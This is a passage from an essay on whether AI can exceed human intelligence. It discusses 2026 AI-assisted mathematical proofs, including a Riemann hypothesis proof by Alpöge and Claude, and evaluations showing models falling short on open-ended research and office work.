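steps, for some fixed δ greater than zero. Most experts believed it, and hundreds of papers relied on it. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI's October release included a proof that the hypothesis is false. However small δ is, some method needs no more than about 2^(δn) steps.

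Experts were wrong about how hard these problems are, which is a reason for caution about using a conjecture of this kind to argue for a permanent limit on machine intelligence. Even so, the new methods may be useless at any practical size, and whether P = NP is still an open question.

The other result established a limit. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ operations, and decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. In October, OpenAI's models found methods that bring it arbitrarily close to 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof in *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths* (2026) that no method can achieve a lower exponent. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was most surprised by the prospect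 of proving any limit above 2.

There is therefore an exact limit on how fast matrices can be multiplied, and people had not reached it. For matrices a million numbers wide, a method that takes n^2.37 steps needs about five times as many as one that takes n^2.25, ignoring constant factors. The models found the faster method before people did, though people might have found it eventually.

### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

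In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. This conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, tightly limits how irregular the distribution of primes can be. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved it. They worked on it for about six weeks and published 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had confirmed the proof and checked that it proved the right statement, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

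Levent Alpöge and Claude did this work together. In his announcement, quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he directed the work towards combining two quite different ideas from a simpler problem. He writes that Claude then produced many of the important steps and "far outpaced me near the finish line". *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

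In August, Anthropic had asked Claude for a proof of the hypothesis and got only an improvement to a known bound. The later success may have come from a better model, from Alpöge's guidance or from both. So the proof is better evidence of what the two can do together than of what Claude can do alone. Their collaboration fits a route to greater-than-human intelligence that Vinge called intelligence amplification, in which people and computers together do what neither could do separately. In 1993, he thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

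Reading the proof's 17 million lines would take about 16 years at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day. But Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people soon shortened the proof to 300,000 lines, and even to 76,000. The 76,000-line version would take less than a month to read. Deutsch would expect people to understand the proof eventually, and he may well be right, but following a proof is still much easier than finding one.

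Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI, also has a draft proof of more than 900 pages, with substantial gaps. If he fills them, he will have shown that one person can prove the hypothesis, though probably not in six weeks.

### Sequences that nobody had written

On 9 October, three days after OpenAI released its 372 results, Landgrebe and Smith predicted that well-designed tests would show machines failing on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". They added that *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper on reasoning models, had already made this obvious. The models in that paper are older than any of the systems that produced these proofs.

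Taken literally, the prediction was already false when it was made. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 different sequences of 20 words. Even if only one in 10^50 makes sense, 10^30 remain, far more than the trillions of words on which developers train models. Nearly every long sentence a model writes is therefore new.

A more generous reading is that machines fail when they haven't seen the solution to a problem or anything close to it. For the First Proof challenge in February 2026, mathematicians chose ten research questions that were unlikely to be in any model's training data, and AI models solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Open problems are a stricter test because a model can't have memorised a complete solution. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably contains more Lean code than people had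 ever written.

However, a new proof may rely on old techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a trick he had used in several unexpected places, replacing one kind of geometric object with another, and says he found it again in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* presents the search for elliptic curves of high rank as an example of AI's current limits. Searches with AI raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November, but they used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

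Sauer still called OpenAI's two solutions "deeply creative" and observed that mathematicians, too, are said to have only a few tricks that they reuse. A new combination of old techniques is also absent from the training material. If machines can find combinations that thousands of experts missed, the prediction is also wrong on the generous reading, at least in mathematics.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer, as they do about Go, that mathematics has fixed rules. That is a reasonable defence of their main argument, but they would have to give up the prediction as they worded it. A machine's performance on work without fixed rules would also become a more important test than its performance in mathematics.

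### Real work

Epoch AI (2026) ran such a test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 82 per cent. A model can have a high average and still fail every task, because a report can get most of its details right and miss the main point.

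Two of the models, both Claude, matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But in research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that more time to criticise their own work wouldn't have helped much.

The two leading models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks but were 17 points apart here, so the index evidently doesn't measure something that matters in office work.

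*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) had reported similar weaknesses in July. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and questions from two unpublished research papers. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program* lists the agents' faults, including poor judgement about what is worth publishing, failure to back out of dead ends, and gradual drift away from the instructions.

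Even in mathematics, someone has to notice which results matter. An intermediate step in OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication is a lower bound on the size of circuits that check a list for duplicates. Researchers had been stuck on bounds of that kind since the early 1970s. OpenAI didn't announce the bound. Two outside computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed it while reading the paper, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. People still have to check this part of the proof.

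Users describe the same unevenness. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that standard. The model wrote six games for a tiny keyboard with no public instructions, and it planned a business after reading public agendas from 201 local governments. But it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. The article's AGI definition is much easier to meet than the one for superhuman general intelligence, because it requires only the level of most experts and leaves out physical work and most dealings with other people.

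### Why checking matters

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Part of the reason is simple probability. Suppose a model has a chance p of producing a correct proof on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one correct proof in n attempts is

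> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a correct proof on each independent attempt, it has a 99.3 per cent chance of producing at least one in 5,000 attempts. Lean rejects the incorrect proofs, so the model can almost always deliver a correct one even though nearly all of its attempts fail.

If the task is instead to write a research plan, and nobody can tell a good plan from a bad one, the extra attempts are useless, because a plan picked at random from the 5,000 has only a one in a thousand chance of being good. Even a fairly reliable judge, which accepts every good plan and only 1 per cent of bad ones, would let through about five good plans and 50 bad ones, so ten in every eleven accepted plans would be bad.

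Checkable answers also help during training, because a computer can reward correct work millions of times without a person. So we would expect machines to surpass people first in fields such as mathematics, even if nothing prevents them from doing so in other fields later.

AI systems can improve on open-ended tasks even as the gap grows. If scores on checkable tasks rise from 50 to 90 while scores on open-ended tasks rise from 30 to 50, the gap doubles. In its November report, METR found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, though they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence.

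### Best in general, if not in every field

A defender of the optimal-brain claim can concede that the brain may not be the best at mathematics and games, and still hold that it is the best general mind. No system of 2026 disproves this, since none beats the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. But the claim covers every possible system, so the defender also needs to explain why no system could combine superhuman mathematics with human judgement.

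The trade-offs that Kelly and Hoel describe might limit machine intelligence if a machine had to get worse at some things to get better at others. Recent models don't show that pattern. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compares Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1. The newer model's score rose from 56.3 to 69.9 per cent on a programming test and from 27.6 to 64.9 per cent on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot. These scores show one general system improving in very different fields at once, though they don't compare the models with people.

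Alpöge's partnership with Claude is a bigger problem for the optimal-brain claim. A person with access to such a model can still do everything they could do before, since they are free to ignore it, and can also solve problems that nobody could solve alone. If the pair doesn't count as one mind, suppose engineers linked an emulation of Alpöge's brain to the model inside a single machine. A defender of the claim would have to say that the link must reduce the emulation's other abilities by as much as it improves its mathematics. People already use these models by typing, without any such loss, so it is hard to see why a closer connection would have to cause one.

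The defender could also make the narrower claim that the brain is optimal at what our ancestors did, such as judging other people and pursuing vague goals. This would explain the pattern of AI successes and failures in 2026 fairly well, but so would the lack of automatic checks for those tasks. Even if the claim is true, the brain is only a constrained optimum.

### The last open-ended abilities

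The unreachable-technology claim fits the evidence of 2026 more easily than the optimal-brain claim does. Its defenders can accept every proof and still hold that machines will become superhuman wherever a computer can check the answers, but never elsewhere. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises a milder possibility, that AI solves the toughest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding.

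The lack of a check on the quality of models' work would make greater-than-human machine intelligence impossible only if no such check could ever be provided. Epoch AI's test suggests that checking is possible but expensive, because its staff could tell that the models' work fell short and could say why. If grading one piece of work takes two hours and costs $200, then 10,000 gradings cost $2 million, which is little for a company that trains frontier models. People also learn judgement without a perfect checker, from advice and from results that arrive late. Such feedback may be too slow or too noisy to train a machine quickly, but that would only delay greater-than-human machine intelligence.

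Failure at a given date is also a poor guide to what comes later. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August and helped to prove it in November. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky that thezvi quotes. Optimists have been badly wrong too. In 1965, Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.
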